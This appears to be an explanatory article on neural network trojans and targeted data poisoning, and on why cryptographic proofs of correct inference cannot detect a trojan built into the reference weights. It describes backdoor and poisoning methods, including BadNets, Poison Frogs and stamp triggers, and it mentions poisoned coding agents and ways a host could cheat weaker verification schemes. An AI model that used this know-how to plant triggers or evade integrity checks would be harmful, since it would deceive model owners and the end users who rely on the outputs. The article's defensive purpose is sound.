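# Detecting neural network trojans and targeted poisoning that correctness checks miss

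## What are trojans and targeted poisoning, and who needs to check for them?

A neural network trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern or condition that an attacker has chosen. On every other input, the network works as its owner expects. In targeted poisoning, a related attack, the attacker corrupts some of the training data so that the network gets certain inputs, or one class of inputs, wrong but handles the rest correctly. These inputs don't need to contain a special pattern. Both attacks barely affect ordinary performance, so ordinary testing tends to miss them. They threaten anyone who buys, rents or downloads a network that somebody else has handled.

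### Networks and the people who handle them

A neural network is a function that takes an input x, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output y = f(W, x), where W is the weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. The input passes through layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer of a classifier gives a score to each possible label. Two networks with the same layout but different weights can behave quite differently, and a person can learn very little about a network's behaviour by reading its weights.

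To find W during training, the trainer takes examples with known labels, uses a loss function to measure how far the network's outputs are from those labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the total loss. During inference, the finished network processes new inputs while W stays fixed. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) pointed out in *BadNets* that training can take weeks on many processors, so many users hand the job to a cloud company or start from weights that someone else has trained.

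Several parties may therefore be involved in turning raw data into a model's answers. A data supplier collects or labels the examples, a trainer trains the model, a model owner holds it and is responsible for it, a host runs it on its own machines, and end users send inputs and act on the outputs. One company can do all of this itself, but often it does not. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes the usual arrangement for serving a model, in which the owner uploads it, the host sets up an interface, and the owner pays for each query. After the upload, the owner no longer sees the weights the host is using.

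### A pair of glasses

The standard example is a face recogniser that controls access to a building or an account. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee) gives a version in which the network correctly labels photographs of the actors Chris Pine and Bae Doona. But it labels anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses "A. J. Buckley", so the wearer gets whatever access Buckley has.

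The glasses are the trigger. The payload is the output or action the attacker wants when the trigger is present, here the label "A. J. Buckley". Two numbers measure how well such an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that the network gets right, which the attacker wants to leave unchanged. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the payload. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the probability that the network returns the attacker's label on a triggered input, and gives 90% as an example of a high rate. When He and colleagues trojaned a face recogniser whose clean accuracy had been 74.8%, the attack success rate was 100%.

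A trojan differs from an adversarial example, which is an input computed to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives an example in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning: researchers printed eyeglass frames that misled untampered face recognition systems. Those frames had to exploit weaknesses the systems already had. A trojan attacker chooses the trigger first and then builds the weakness into the network, so an ordinary pair of reading glasses can be the trigger. NIST adds the practical condition that the trigger be rare in normal use, since the owner would soon notice the problem if half the staff wore the same frames.

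The modern literature began with *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues considered a user who sends a network's architecture and training data to an outside trainer and gets weights back. Because the user fixes the architecture, the trainer can't add a second network to detect the trigger and has to train the requested network to detect it. Gu and colleagues did this by adding triggered images with false labels to the training set. Their street-sign detector misclassified a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as another sign, while its accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. The trojan also survived when they retrained a classifier of American signs on Swedish ones, and accuracy still dropped by 25% on average when the trigger appeared.

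The glasses example comes from Chen and colleagues, who were working at about the same time. Their attacker didn't know the network or the rest of the training data and could only add a few examples. About 50 poisoned samples in a training set of some 600,000 were enough for an attack success rate above 90%.

The Buckley example comes from *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), where the trigger was a small semi-transparent stamp. The attacker starts with a trained network and needs none of its training data. First, the attacker finds an internal unit that responds easily to the part of the image where the stamp will go, and computes the stamp's pixel values that excite this unit most. Next, the attacker works backwards from each output label to create synthetic images that the network classifies with confidence, and uses them as substitute training data. Finally,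 the attacker retrains the later layers on those images with and without the stamp, so that exciting the unit leads to the output "A. J. Buckley" and the network's other behavior stays roughly the same. The attack took minutes to hours. Across five networks, it added 2.35% on average to the errors on the original data, and the networks gave the attacker's output for 96.58% of the stamped originals.

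A wrong name is a mild payload by current standards. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu et al., 2026) describes attacks on coding agents, which are models that write and run software. In these attacks, poisoned datasets or poisoned copies of the weights can lead to remote code execution, where the attacker runs commands on the victim's machine.

### Targeted poisoning, in two senses

Researchers use "targeted poisoning" for two rather different things.

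Targeted poisoning sometimes means making a model fail on a whole class of inputs. He et al. fine-tuned a traffic-sign recogniser on malicious examples to make it misread every "Stop" sign, even without a sticker on the sign, while still classifying other signs as before. They call the attack error-generic if the attacker accepts any wrong answer, and error-specific if the attacker wants a particular one. In their experiments, the error-generic attack caused 98.6% of stop signs to be misread, and the error-specific attack, which aimed for "Speed 100km", had a success rate of 87.3%.

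In the other usage a single chosen input fails. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to arrange this without so much as a false label. Call the input that should fail t, and let b be an ordinary image from the class that the attacker wants t to fall into. The attacker looks for a poison image x that makes the following sum small:

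‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here g(x) is the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer, its internal description of the image, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The second term keeps x looking like b, a dog, so an honest labeller labels it "dog". The first term makes the network's internal description of x similar to that of t. When the trainer retrains on the poisoned set, the boundary between the classes moves to put x among the dogs, and t tends to move with it because their internal descriptions are similar.

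This attack worked on all 1,099 targets in a task of telling dogs from fish, using one poison image per attempt. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2% from 99.5%. The conditions favoured the attacker because only the last layer was retrained, and it had more weights than there were training images, so the network could fit every example it saw. When Shafahi and colleagues trained the whole network, they needed about 50 poison images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

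The two senses call for different checks. A tester with a few dozen labelled stop signs will find the class-wide attack, provided the tester looks at results class by class; Gu and colleagues made much the same point about an earlier attack of that kind. The single-input attack is far harder to catch from outside, since the one photograph that fails is an ordinary photograph and the tester would have to happen on it. (Poisoning that degrades everything, which researchers call indiscriminate, shows up in any routine accuracy test.)

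"Targeted" has another meaning that can confuse readers. Gu and colleagues call an attack targeted when the attacker chooses the wrong output. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) noticed the confusion in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* and used separate terms. They use "targeted" or "indiscriminate" to describe which inputs fail, and "error-specific" or "error-generic" to describe whether the attacker wants a particular wrong output. Their convention is clearer, and under it an attack that affects only stop signs is targeted whether or not the attacker cares how the car misclassifies them.

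### Where an attacker can act

An attacker has four places to intervene, and each leaves a different party with reason to check.

1. The training data. An insider on a collection team can add a few dozen examples, and an outsider can leave images on the web for an automated collector to pick up. The trainer is the one who can still inspect the data, and so has the first duty to do so.

2. The training run. A dishonest trainer can do anything that yields acceptable weights: add examples, change the learning rate or, as Gu and colleagues allow, set the weights by hand. NIST also lists tampering with the training code, including its random number generator. Here the model owner who outsourced the work needs the check, and clean data are no protection.

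3. The stored weights. Someone can alter a finished model on a disk or in transit, or download it, trojan it and publish it again. This concerns everybody who uses open models. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, passes on a warning from the company ProjectDiscovery that any open model with edited weights can carry a trojan and still pass its evaluations. The company's main example is "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the ability to refuse requests. Uploaders now make this edit routinely, and people download the results without checking what else has changed.

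4. The served model. The host may run different weights from those it received. Its motive can be thrift: He and colleagues cite a compression method that shrinks one image classifier 49-fold for a loss of 0.33% in accuracy, which a customer would hardly notice. The same opportunity lets a host, or an intruder on its machines, serve a trojaned copy. The owner and the end users are both exposed, and neither can see the weights in use.

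It is hard to say how often these attacks happen outside the laboratory. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in practice and lists three documented cases. Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, spammers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's filter, and someone submitted doctored variants of a ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to make it misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from what the public sent them, and none of the cases involved a trigger in NIST's account. This is only weak evidence that trojans are rare, because a trojan that nobody has triggered leaves no incident to document.

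### What a checker can hold on to

Checking whether someone has altered a model requires a reference model, which is the exact set of weights against which a checker compares a served model or an output. An owner who trained a network and kept a copy has one. Someone who downloaded a network from a stranger has only the stranger's file to use as a reference, and if that file already contains a trojan, so does the reference model.

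A commitment fixes the reference model in public. The owner runs the weights through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and publishes the string. Nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string, so anyone who later receives the weights can check them by hashing them and comparing the result. The method fails when the checker has to trust the host about which model it is running. As He and colleagues observe, a dishonest host can return the original file, or its hash, on request while it answers queries with a different model.

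A trusted execution environment, such as Intel's SGX, narrows that gap. It is a protected part of a processor that uses a key inside the chip to sign an attestation of which program it ran. If the program loads and hashes the weights, the attestation can cover them too, provided the client trusts the chip's maker.

What a checker can do also depends on access to the network. White-box access means seeing the weights, while black-box access means only sending inputs and reading outputs. NIST adds a "gray-box" range for partial knowledge. Security researchers mostly apply these terms to attackers, but they describe defenders just as well. An owner who has uploaded a network to a host has white-box access to the reference model they kept and black-box access to whatever the host is running.

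Finally, "checking the outputs" can mean two things. The first is comparing answers with known labels. The user in *BadNets* does this, accepting the trainer's weights if accuracy on a private test set reaches an agreed level. This test measures whether the answers are correct, and only for the inputs in the set. If no photograph in the set shows the glasses, adding more photographs without them will not help.

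The other is a correctness check, which tests whether a returned output equals f(W, x) for a stated W and x, not whether the output is true. A face recogniser with 74.8% accuracy misnames about a quarter of its test faces, and these mistakes all pass because the network did compute them. A host that skips the network and guesses the right name still fails. An owner with the weights and enough hardware can run this check by recomputing f(W, x), but most clients outsourced the computation because they lacked one or the other, so they need a proof from the server.

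## How can a server prove that it computed a network correctly?

Computer scientists call this problem verifiable computing. A server does a calculation for a client and returns the result with a proof, which the client can check with less work than redoing the calculation. Such methods existed long before 2017, but producing the proof often took the server orders of magnitude more work than the calculation itself. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) presented what they believed was the first such scheme for deep networks, and kept the extra work low by restricting the kind of network it accepts. The scheme was meant to catch hosts that save computation by running a smaller network, and malware that changes the server's answers.

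SafetyNets is an interactive proof. The client sends a batch of inputs, the server returns its claimed outputs, and the client asks a series of random questions that an honest server can always answer. A dishonest server might pass by luck, and the soundness error is the largest probability that the client accepts a false claim.

### Turning a network into arithmetic

The protocol handles only additions and multiplications over a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a large prime p. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 60 is 19. Multiplying by weights uses only these operations, but much of the rest of a network doesn't. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, which requires a comparison, so Ghodsi and colleagues used squaring instead. They also replaced max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each patch of an image, with sum pooling, which adds the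 values. The softmax function that turns the final scores into probabilities can stay because the client computes it.

Training still uses ordinary decimals. Afterwards, the owner multiplies the weights and inputs by scaling constants and rounds them to whole numbers. Larger constants preserve more precision, but squaring makes the numbers grow quickly from layer to layer, and a number too large for the field wraps around and makes the answer wrong. With p = 2^61 − 1, the field can represent values from about −10^18 to 10^18.

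The client also needs a way to test a whole table of numbers by looking at one value. For example, if a table holds 4 at position 0 and 7 at position 1, the line 4 + 3t passes through both entries and equals 19 at t = 5. Changing the second entry to 8 changes the line to 4 + 4t, which equals 24 at t = 5. Two different lines meet at most once, so comparing them at a random t nearly always exposes the change. A bigger table needs one variable for each binary digit of an entry's position. The table's multilinear extension is the polynomial in these variables that matches every entry and raises no variable above the first power. For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix, it has 20 variables.

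### Checking a sum without adding it up

The core of SafetyNets is the sum-check protocol, which dates from the early 1990s. Suppose the server claims that g(a, b) = 3ab + 2a + b, summed over all a and b in {0, 1}, equals 9 modulo 101. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the claim is true. Four values are easy to add, but with 40 variables there would be about a trillion. The protocol lets the client check the claim without adding all the values, as follows.

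1. The server adds over b only and sends the resulting polynomial in a, which is h(a) = g(a, 0) + g(a, 1) = 7a + 1.
2. The client checks that h(0) + h(1) = 1 + 8 = 9.
3. The client picks a random value for a, say 5, and computes h(5) = 36. The new claim is that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36, which has one variable fewer.
4. The server sends g(5, b) = 16b + 10. The client checks that 10 + 26 = 36, picks b = 7 and gets 122, which is 21 modulo 101.
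5. The client computes g(5, 7) directly from the formula, also gets 21, and accepts.

Now suppose the server claims that the sum is 10. The true h, 7a + 1, fails the client's check because h(0) + h(1) = 9, so the server has to send a different polynomial, such as 8a + 1, which passes because 1 + 9 = 10. But the two polynomials agree only at a = 0. If the client picks 5, the server must now defend a sum of 41 when the true sum is 36, so it has to lie again in the next round. At the end, the client evaluates g itself and detects the false claim.

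A cheating server goes undetected only if the client randomly picks a value where the false polynomial equals the true one. With n variables, each raised to at most the power d, the chance is at most nd/p. Here that is 2/101, or about 2%. With p = 2^61 − 1, the chance over the same two rounds would be less than 1 in 10^18.

### From the output back to the input

For one layer, let Y be the matrix of incoming numbers, with one column per input in the batch. Let W be the weights and Z = WY the result before squaring. A tilde marks a multilinear extension. The client starts at the output and works backwards.

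1. The server sends Z for the last layer, and the client applies softmax to get the answers.
2. The client picks a random point (q, r) and evaluates Z̃(q, r) from the numbers it has just received.
3. Because Z = WY, this value should equal the sum over j of W̃(q, j) · Ỹ(j, r), where j runs over all binary positions. The two parties run sum-check on that sum. It ends at a random point s with a claim about W̃(q, s) · Ỹ(s, r).
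4. The client computes W̃(q, s) from its own copy of the weights. The server supplies Ỹ(s, r), which the client has yet to check.
5. Y holds the squares of the previous layer's results, so a second sum-check turns the claim about Ỹ into a claim about the previous layer's Z̃.
6. The parties repeat this until they reach the input, which the client has and can check.

A server that reports a false output must therefore make a false claim about the layer below, then about the layer below that, and so on down to the input, which the client already knows.

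The client must do the weight check in step 4 itself, using its own copy of the weights as the reference model. If the server ran different weights and they changed any output in the batch, the client will almost certainly reject the whole batch. The check requires the client to hold all the weights and read through them once per batch.

Reading the weights once still takes far less computation than applying them to every input, so the client saves more work on larger batches. For a four-layer speech network and batches of 256 to 2,048 inputs, Ghodsi and colleagues found that the client could check the results 8 to 80 times faster than it could run the network. The server's work rose by less than 5%, and the two sides exchanged under 8 kilobytes of proof messages. The soundness error is at most 3b(n₀ + n₁ + … + n_L)/p, where b is the batch size and the n's are the layer widths. With p = 2^61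 − 1, the error stays below 2^−30, about one in a billion.

The restrictions reduce accuracy only slightly on these tasks. The main reported accuracies are 99.4% on handwritten digits and 75.22% on speech sounds. The whole-number versions, using the larger prime 2^127 − 1, had error rates of 0.63% and 25.7%. But these networks were tiny by present standards, and today's language models don't use squaring as their activation.

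### Proofs that keep the weights secret

A company that sells access to a closed model will not give its clients the weights, so they can't do step 4. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem by convincing the client that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company publishes a commitment to the weights once. When the protocol requires a value such as W̃(q, s), the server proves that the committed weights yield it, and random masking keeps the proof from revealing the weights. The client then has to rely on someone else to confirm that the company committed to the right model.

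Later systems made two further changes. Many handle functions such as ReLU and softmax with lookup arguments, in which a table lists the permitted input-output pairs and the server proves that every step used a pair from the table. Most also replace the live exchange with a proof that anyone can check later. To do this, the server derives each "random" question by hashing everything it has sent so far. But a server working alone can try one false proof after another until the hash produces a question it can answer, so a one-in-a-billion chance of accepting a false proof, which is small enough for a live exchange, is too large here.

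The early systems were slow. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) collects the figures below for ZKML, zkLLM and zkGPT, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) gives those for Sable and FlashProve.

| System | Model | Hardware | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million weights | 128 virtual CPUs | 3,652 s |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | one A100 GPU | 803 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | CPU | 21.8 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion | one H100 GPU | about 111 tokens per second, in batches |
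| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | one RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, since the hardware and the amounts of text differ. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), going from 4 to 32 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) multiplied the proving time for GPT-2 by about 1.8. Still, the improvement across the rows is large. Anthropic released FlashProve in November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons for it: a routing service might secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker might tamper with the stream of tokens. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times.

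FlashProve hides the weights, and its proofs are about 18.8 megabytes each. By default, a proof covers only one token, the model's top choice after a 1,024-token window. Sable's proof covers a whole reply, including the random choice of each token and where the reply stops. But it isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg intends it for open models, where anyone can recompute the commitment from the public weights. The proof for 4,096 tokens is 135 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

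Both systems rest on standard cryptographic assumptions and have very small soundness errors; Solberg calculates 2^−103 for the interactive form of Sable. Their weakness is that a client who wants the guarantee has to accept answers from a slightly different model. Models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of the additions and on which other requests share the batch. A proof needs an exact function, so both systems replace the model with a whole-number version. Sable's version picks the same top token as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% of positions on one set of texts and 9.4% on another.

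### Trusting the chip

A trusted execution environment replaces the cryptographic proof, and the arithmetic it requires, with an attestation signed by the chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) groups the two methods together because both give assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input. The hardware can also keep the program and the input confidential.

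Running a model in the protected mode of an H100 adds far less overhead than the other method. According to Song, it reduces throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. The model runs in its normal floating-point form, so the server doesn't need a substitute model.

In exchange, the client has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and assume that nobody has opened up the chip or read its secrets from side effects such as power use. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes NVIDIA's whitepaper on the H100, which puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" out of scope. This exclusion matters when the host is the suspect, because the host has physical access to the machine.

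### Comparing fingerprints

A checker that has the weights can run the model again and compare results. Machines that run the model correctly can still round differently, so the methods in this family compare approximately. In TOPLOC, a scheme from 2025, the server records the largest values in the model's last hidden layer and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The checker passes the finished text through its own copy of the model once, which is faster than generating the text, and tests whether the values agree to within normal rounding error.

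DiFR, also from 2025, has the server and the checker use the same random seed, so an honest server should choose nearly the same tokens as the checker. It can also compare compressed versions of the network's activations, the numbers its units produce while computing an answer. Song reports that DiFR detects a model whose weights were reduced to 4 bits with an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a randomly chosen dishonest run scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one over 99.9% of the time.

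These methods provide statistical evidence, but no theorem rules out a clever forgery. They suit an owner who uploaded a network to a host and kept a copy, but a customer of a closed model cannot use them without the weights and the hidden parts of the prompt. Such a customer could instead send the same request to two servers and use a protocol to find the first step where their calculations differ. This works if at least one server is honest and both can reproduce the calculation exactly. Song notes that the reproducible operations in one such system, Verde, slow inference on a single GPU by 58 to 98%.

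### Following one path through the network

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle ground between a full proof and a rerun. The server has publicly committed to the weights, and it also commits to the execution trace, which lists every activation in the network. The client then picks a random output unit. The server reveals that unit's activation, the activations that feed into it and the weights on those connections, and the client checks that these inputs and weights produce the activation. The client then picks one of the feeding units at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the input.

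Picking isolated units instead of following a path didn't work well, because differences between models tended to appear only in the later layers. A spot check in an early layer would usually pass even if the server had run a different model.

The advantage of this method is its speed. On Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds and opening an entry took a few thousandths of a millisecond, while zkLLM took 388.3 seconds on the same machine. The faster method's proof is larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes for zkLLM, and it reveals the weights along the path.

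The guarantee is also much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues call it other-model soundness. It covers a server that runs a different model and honestly commits to that model's trace, provided the model's output on the query differs substantially from the correct one. Full soundness would also cover a server that makes up an arbitrary trace. Other-model soundness rests on the empirical assumption that models with different outputs have traces different enough for a random path to reveal the difference. To support this assumption, Anchuri and colleagues compared two image classifiers on 176,100 random paths, and Llama 2 with its chat version on 25 pieces of text. They found measurable differences on every path. They also tried to forge traces for the chat model by numerical optimisation, and none of about 3.5 million paths through the forgeries came close to the honest activations.

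This evidence is incomplete because the experiments measure how far a forged trace lies from the honest one, while the client checks only whether each unit on the path agrees with the units that feed it. A forger can change one unit and correctly recompute everything after it, producing a trace that is far from the honest one but inconsistent only at that unit. Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that in a layer of N units, a single path finds such a change with probability 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 units, the client would need about 2,800 independent paths to have an even chance of finding it. They leave full soundness for language models as an open problem, and suggest using the scheme where a server answers many queries and faces a penalty if a client catches it cheating.

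### Sampling the model that really runs

FlashProve-Next, which Song, an independent researcher, published in November 2026, also checks random pieces of the computation. But it wraps the checks in a zero-knowledge proof and works with the floating-point model that the provider actually serves. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for choosing tokens. Each proof then establishes three things:

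- the provider holds a record of a computation that fits this commitment and produced this reply to this request;
- the share of the computation, weighted by cost, that lies outside the permitted rounding error is below a threshold σ;
- the share of generated tokens that break the rule for choosing them is below a threshold ρ.

While the model runs as usual, software records its intermediate values. Once the reply is complete, the provider commits to this record. A hash of the commitment and the reply then selects blocks of computation at random, with a higher chance for blocks that take more computation. The proof recomputes each selected block from its recorded inputs and tests whether the recorded output is close enough. Rounding errors don't build up across blocks because each block starts from the values the model actually used. The permitted error is based on published bounds for how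 the hardware rounds each type of operation, rather than on a fixed percentage.

Both thresholds are 0.5 by default, so a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song chose this value with money-saving cheats in mind, which tend to affect most of the computation. When a server secretly ran a 0.5-billion-weight model in place of a 0.6-billion-weight one, steps making up at least 82% of the compute were out of bounds. With 4-bit weights, the figure was 68%.

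If half of the computation is bad, each sample has an even chance of landing on it, and ten samples would miss it about once in a thousand tries. Because the provider can retry in private, Song allows for 2^64 attempts and still wants the total chance of success below 2^−40. That takes 105 samples from each of three pools (prompt processing, reply generation, and token choice), or 315 in total. Thresholds of 0.1 would raise the total to 2,073. If the client or an auditor supplies the random seed after the provider has committed, private retries no longer help much. Song then uses 153 samples for a soundness error of 2^−20, about one in a million.

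Song also found a loophole in an early design. A server could skip half of the layers and record zeros as the inputs to the missing blocks. Zero times any weight is zero, so those blocks passed the check, and only 0.01% of the computation was counted as out of bounds although the server had avoided 38% of it. The remedy is to check each sampled block together with the blocks that feed it, up to three steps back. The prover that Song timed with 315 samples goes back only one step.

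Honest servers seem to pass reliably. Across five models, Song found no false rejections in 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication. But when a default PyTorch option was on, most of the long matrix multiplications that Song tested during prompt processing exceeded the bounds, so an honest provider who left the option on couldn't produce valid proofs.

Proving is still slow. For a model with 0.6 billion weights and 152 tokens of text, a proof with 315 samples took 3,878 seconds on a consumer graphics card, about 1,000 times as long as the inference. A newer prover on a larger card, with 153 samples, took 570 seconds in all, including 450 for the proof itself. That is about 103 times the inference time. The proof is 8 megabytes and takes 11 seconds to check. A run on a model with 4 billion weights took 273 seconds but used only six samples, far too few for a useful guarantee. Song therefore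 suggests that providers commit to every reply but prove only a random selection of at most 1%.

The thresholds can also miss an attacker who isn't trying to save money. A server could do all the work honestly and then change one token in a 500-token reply. The 105 samples of token choices would include that token about 19% of the time, and the server could retry in private until they didn't. Song lists such small edits among the things the system doesn't protect against, and treats backdoors in the committed weights as outside the scope of verifiable inference.

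## Why does a trojaned model pass a correctness check?

A correctness check tests whether an answer follows from a given set of weights, and a trojan is part of those weights. If the reference model contains a trojan, the payload is the correct output whenever the trigger appears, and an honest server can prove that it computed that output correctly. Ghodsi and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that SafetyNets "cannot catch any inherent mis-classifications due to the model itself", only errors that arise when the server computes the model incorrectly. Two of them, Gu and Garg, also worked on *BadNets*, which appeared the same year.

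### One answer and all possible answers

For a reference model W, a correctness check establishes that y = f(W, x) for the particular x that the client sent, but freedom from trojans is a claim about f(W, x) for every x that anyone might send. Even a client who has verified a million answers doesn't know how W will behave on the next input. This would be true even if the check's soundness error were zero, so stronger cryptography doesn't help.

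Checking every input is infeasible. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible photographs has more than 362,000 digits. Even a complete table of inputs and proven outputs would not be enough to identify a trojan, because the payloads would appear as correct entries and the checker would still need a way to tell which entries the attacker had planted.

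Let P(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Under the definition that Gu and colleagues use, a network is trojaned if, for every x with P(x) = 1, its label differs from the label that an honestly trained network would give. A correctness check doesn't test for this, because it involves neither P nor the honest network. A user who outsourced the training has no honest network to compare with. The computation doesn't look suspicious either because, as Gu and colleagues point out, recognising some property of an input and treating such inputs specially is an ordinary use of a neural network.

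### A small example

Suppose a classifier takes three numbers, x₁, x₂ and t, and scores two labels, A and B. The number t represents the brightness of one corner of an image, which is normally below 8. The clean model gives A a score of x₁ and B a score of x₂, ignores t, and returns the label with the higher score. The trojaned model adds 10·ReLU(t − 8) to B's score. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so this term has no effect until t exceeds 8.

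| Input (x₁, x₂, t) | Clean model | Trojaned model |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 3) | (6, 2), label A | (6, 2), label A |
| (6, 2, 9) | (6, 2), label A | (6, 12), label B |

On the second input, ReLU(9 − 8) is 1, so B rises from 2 to 12 and the label changes.

Suppose the server returns (6, 12) for this input with a proof. If the trojaned weights are the reference model, the server has to prove that 12 = 2 + 10·ReLU(9 − 8). This is true, so the client accepts. A server that returned the harmless answer (6, 2) would fail the check. If the clean weights are the reference model, the second score is x₂, which is 2 here, so the server has to prove that 2 = 12. This is false, so the client rejects the answer except with the tiny probability given by the soundness error.

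On the first input, a host that has secretly installed the trojaned model returns (6, 2), the same answer as the clean model. If the host has kept a copy of the clean weights, it can use them to produce a valid proof. The check confirms the answer but not which weights are on the host's disk. A trojaned copy could therefore run behind a verified service for months, passing every check, until someone sends the trigger. Whether the trojan is caught then depends on whether anyone checks that answer.

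### Can SafetyNets detect subtle changes?

*VerIDeep* (He et al., 2018) proposes a way for an owner to test a served model from outside. It dismisses SafetyNets as an alternative because SafetyNets "can hardly detect some subtle model integrity attacks", meaning attacks that change the weights slightly and leave the answers to normal inputs intact.

The SafetyNets client checks every layer against its own copy of the weights W, so it can catch small or selective changes. The soundness error doesn't depend on how far the attacker moved the weights or how many inputs the change affects. If the reference model gives 2, the client rejects 12, and it also rejects an answer that is off by one unit in the last place. If the altered weights don't change the answer to a query, the client accepts it because it is correct. Ghodsi and colleagues considered selective attacks, such as malware that always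 misclassifies a certain digit or lets certain users past a face recognition system.

The error probably comes from a misreading. Later in the same paper, He and colleagues describe a customer who sends inputs to the cloud and compares the returned labels with reference outputs, and they attribute this method to SafetyNets. That comparison would miss a trojan unless one of the inputs contained the trigger. But a SafetyNets client doesn't have or need reference outputs. It can check the answer to an input that nobody has run through the model before, including a photograph of an intruder in the attacker's glasses.

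The 2019 conference version drops the claim. In it, He and colleagues object that SafetyNets works only for networks with polynomial activation functions and doesn't support max pooling. This objection is correct, and it mattered for their experiments, because SafetyNets couldn't have produced a proof for the face recogniser they trojaned, a VGG-16 network that uses both ReLU and max pooling.

In the setting that He and colleagues describe, the owner uploads the model but end users send most of the queries. An owner who checks only the answers to their own test images will probably never check the answer to an image that contains the trigger.

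The worry also applies to some of the cheaper checks that came later. One is the path-sampling method of Anchuri and colleagues. For a query x drawn from some distribution, a reference model W and a substitute W′, its other-model soundness has the form

Pr[ f(W, x) and f(W′, x) differ by more than δ, and the check passes ] ≤ ε.

Suppose W′ is a trojaned copy of W and one query in a million contains the trigger. The two outputs then differ only on those queries, so the probability on the left can't exceed 10⁻⁶, even if the check passes every triggered answer. A guarantee with ε = 0.001 would hold but provide no protection against the trojan.

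The path test can also miss a trojan on a triggered query, because each path starts at a single random output. In the small example, suppose the clean model already contains a unit that computes ReLU(t − 8) but gives it zero weight, and the attacker changes only the weight from that unit to B. A path that starts at A misses this change, so one path catches the trojan half the time. In a classifier with 1,000 labels, 999 out of 1,000 paths would miss a trojan that changes only the weights feeding one label's score. The experiments that support the method compared separately trained or extensively retrained models, whose weights differ throughout, so they provide little evidence about a change this local.

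### When the reference model already contains the trojan

The most serious gap is a bad reference model, because better proofs cannot close it. Once an owner has committed to trojaned weights, every proof confirms that the server ran the trojaned model faithfully.

Anchuri and colleagues note that the two sides in any verifiable computing protocol must first agree on the "ground truth", the function that the server is supposed to compute. They assume that this function is an already correctly trained model. *VerIDeep*, which tests the model from outside, similarly assumes that the owner trained the model locally or downloaded it from a "publicly verified model zoo", and does not explain how the zoo's operators would verify the model.

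A commitment can even hinder a repair. If a host finds and removes the trojan, the repaired weights no longer match the published commitment, and answers that differ from the trojaned model's will fail the check. The owner then has to publish a new commitment and persuade clients to accept it. But a commitment does prevent an attacker from showing an inspector clean weights while serving trojaned ones to everyone else, provided clients check their answers against the weights the inspector examined.

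### When the sender of the trigger is not the one who checks

Suppose a camera at a building's entrance sends photographs to a host, which returns a name and a proof, and a controller decides whether to open the door. The reference model is clean, but the host is running a trojaned copy. If the controller checks each proof before it opens the door, the attack fails when the intruder arrives in the attacker's glasses. If the controller instead accepts the name without checking the proof, and the owner verifies a few test photographs each morning, those checks all pass and the intruder gets in.

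The party that relies on an answer should therefore be the one to check it, even when another party sent the query. An attacker who sends the triggered input and passes the result to someone else has no reason to ask for a proof or to report a bad one.

In an interactive protocol such as SafetyNets, the client is convinced because it chose the random questions itself. A third party who sees only a record of the exchange can't tell whether the client and server invented it together. A proof without live questions can be passed on for others to check. Song designed FlashProve-Next so that anyone with the commitment, the request, the visible reply and the proof can do the check. The door controller could therefore refuse to open without such a proof.

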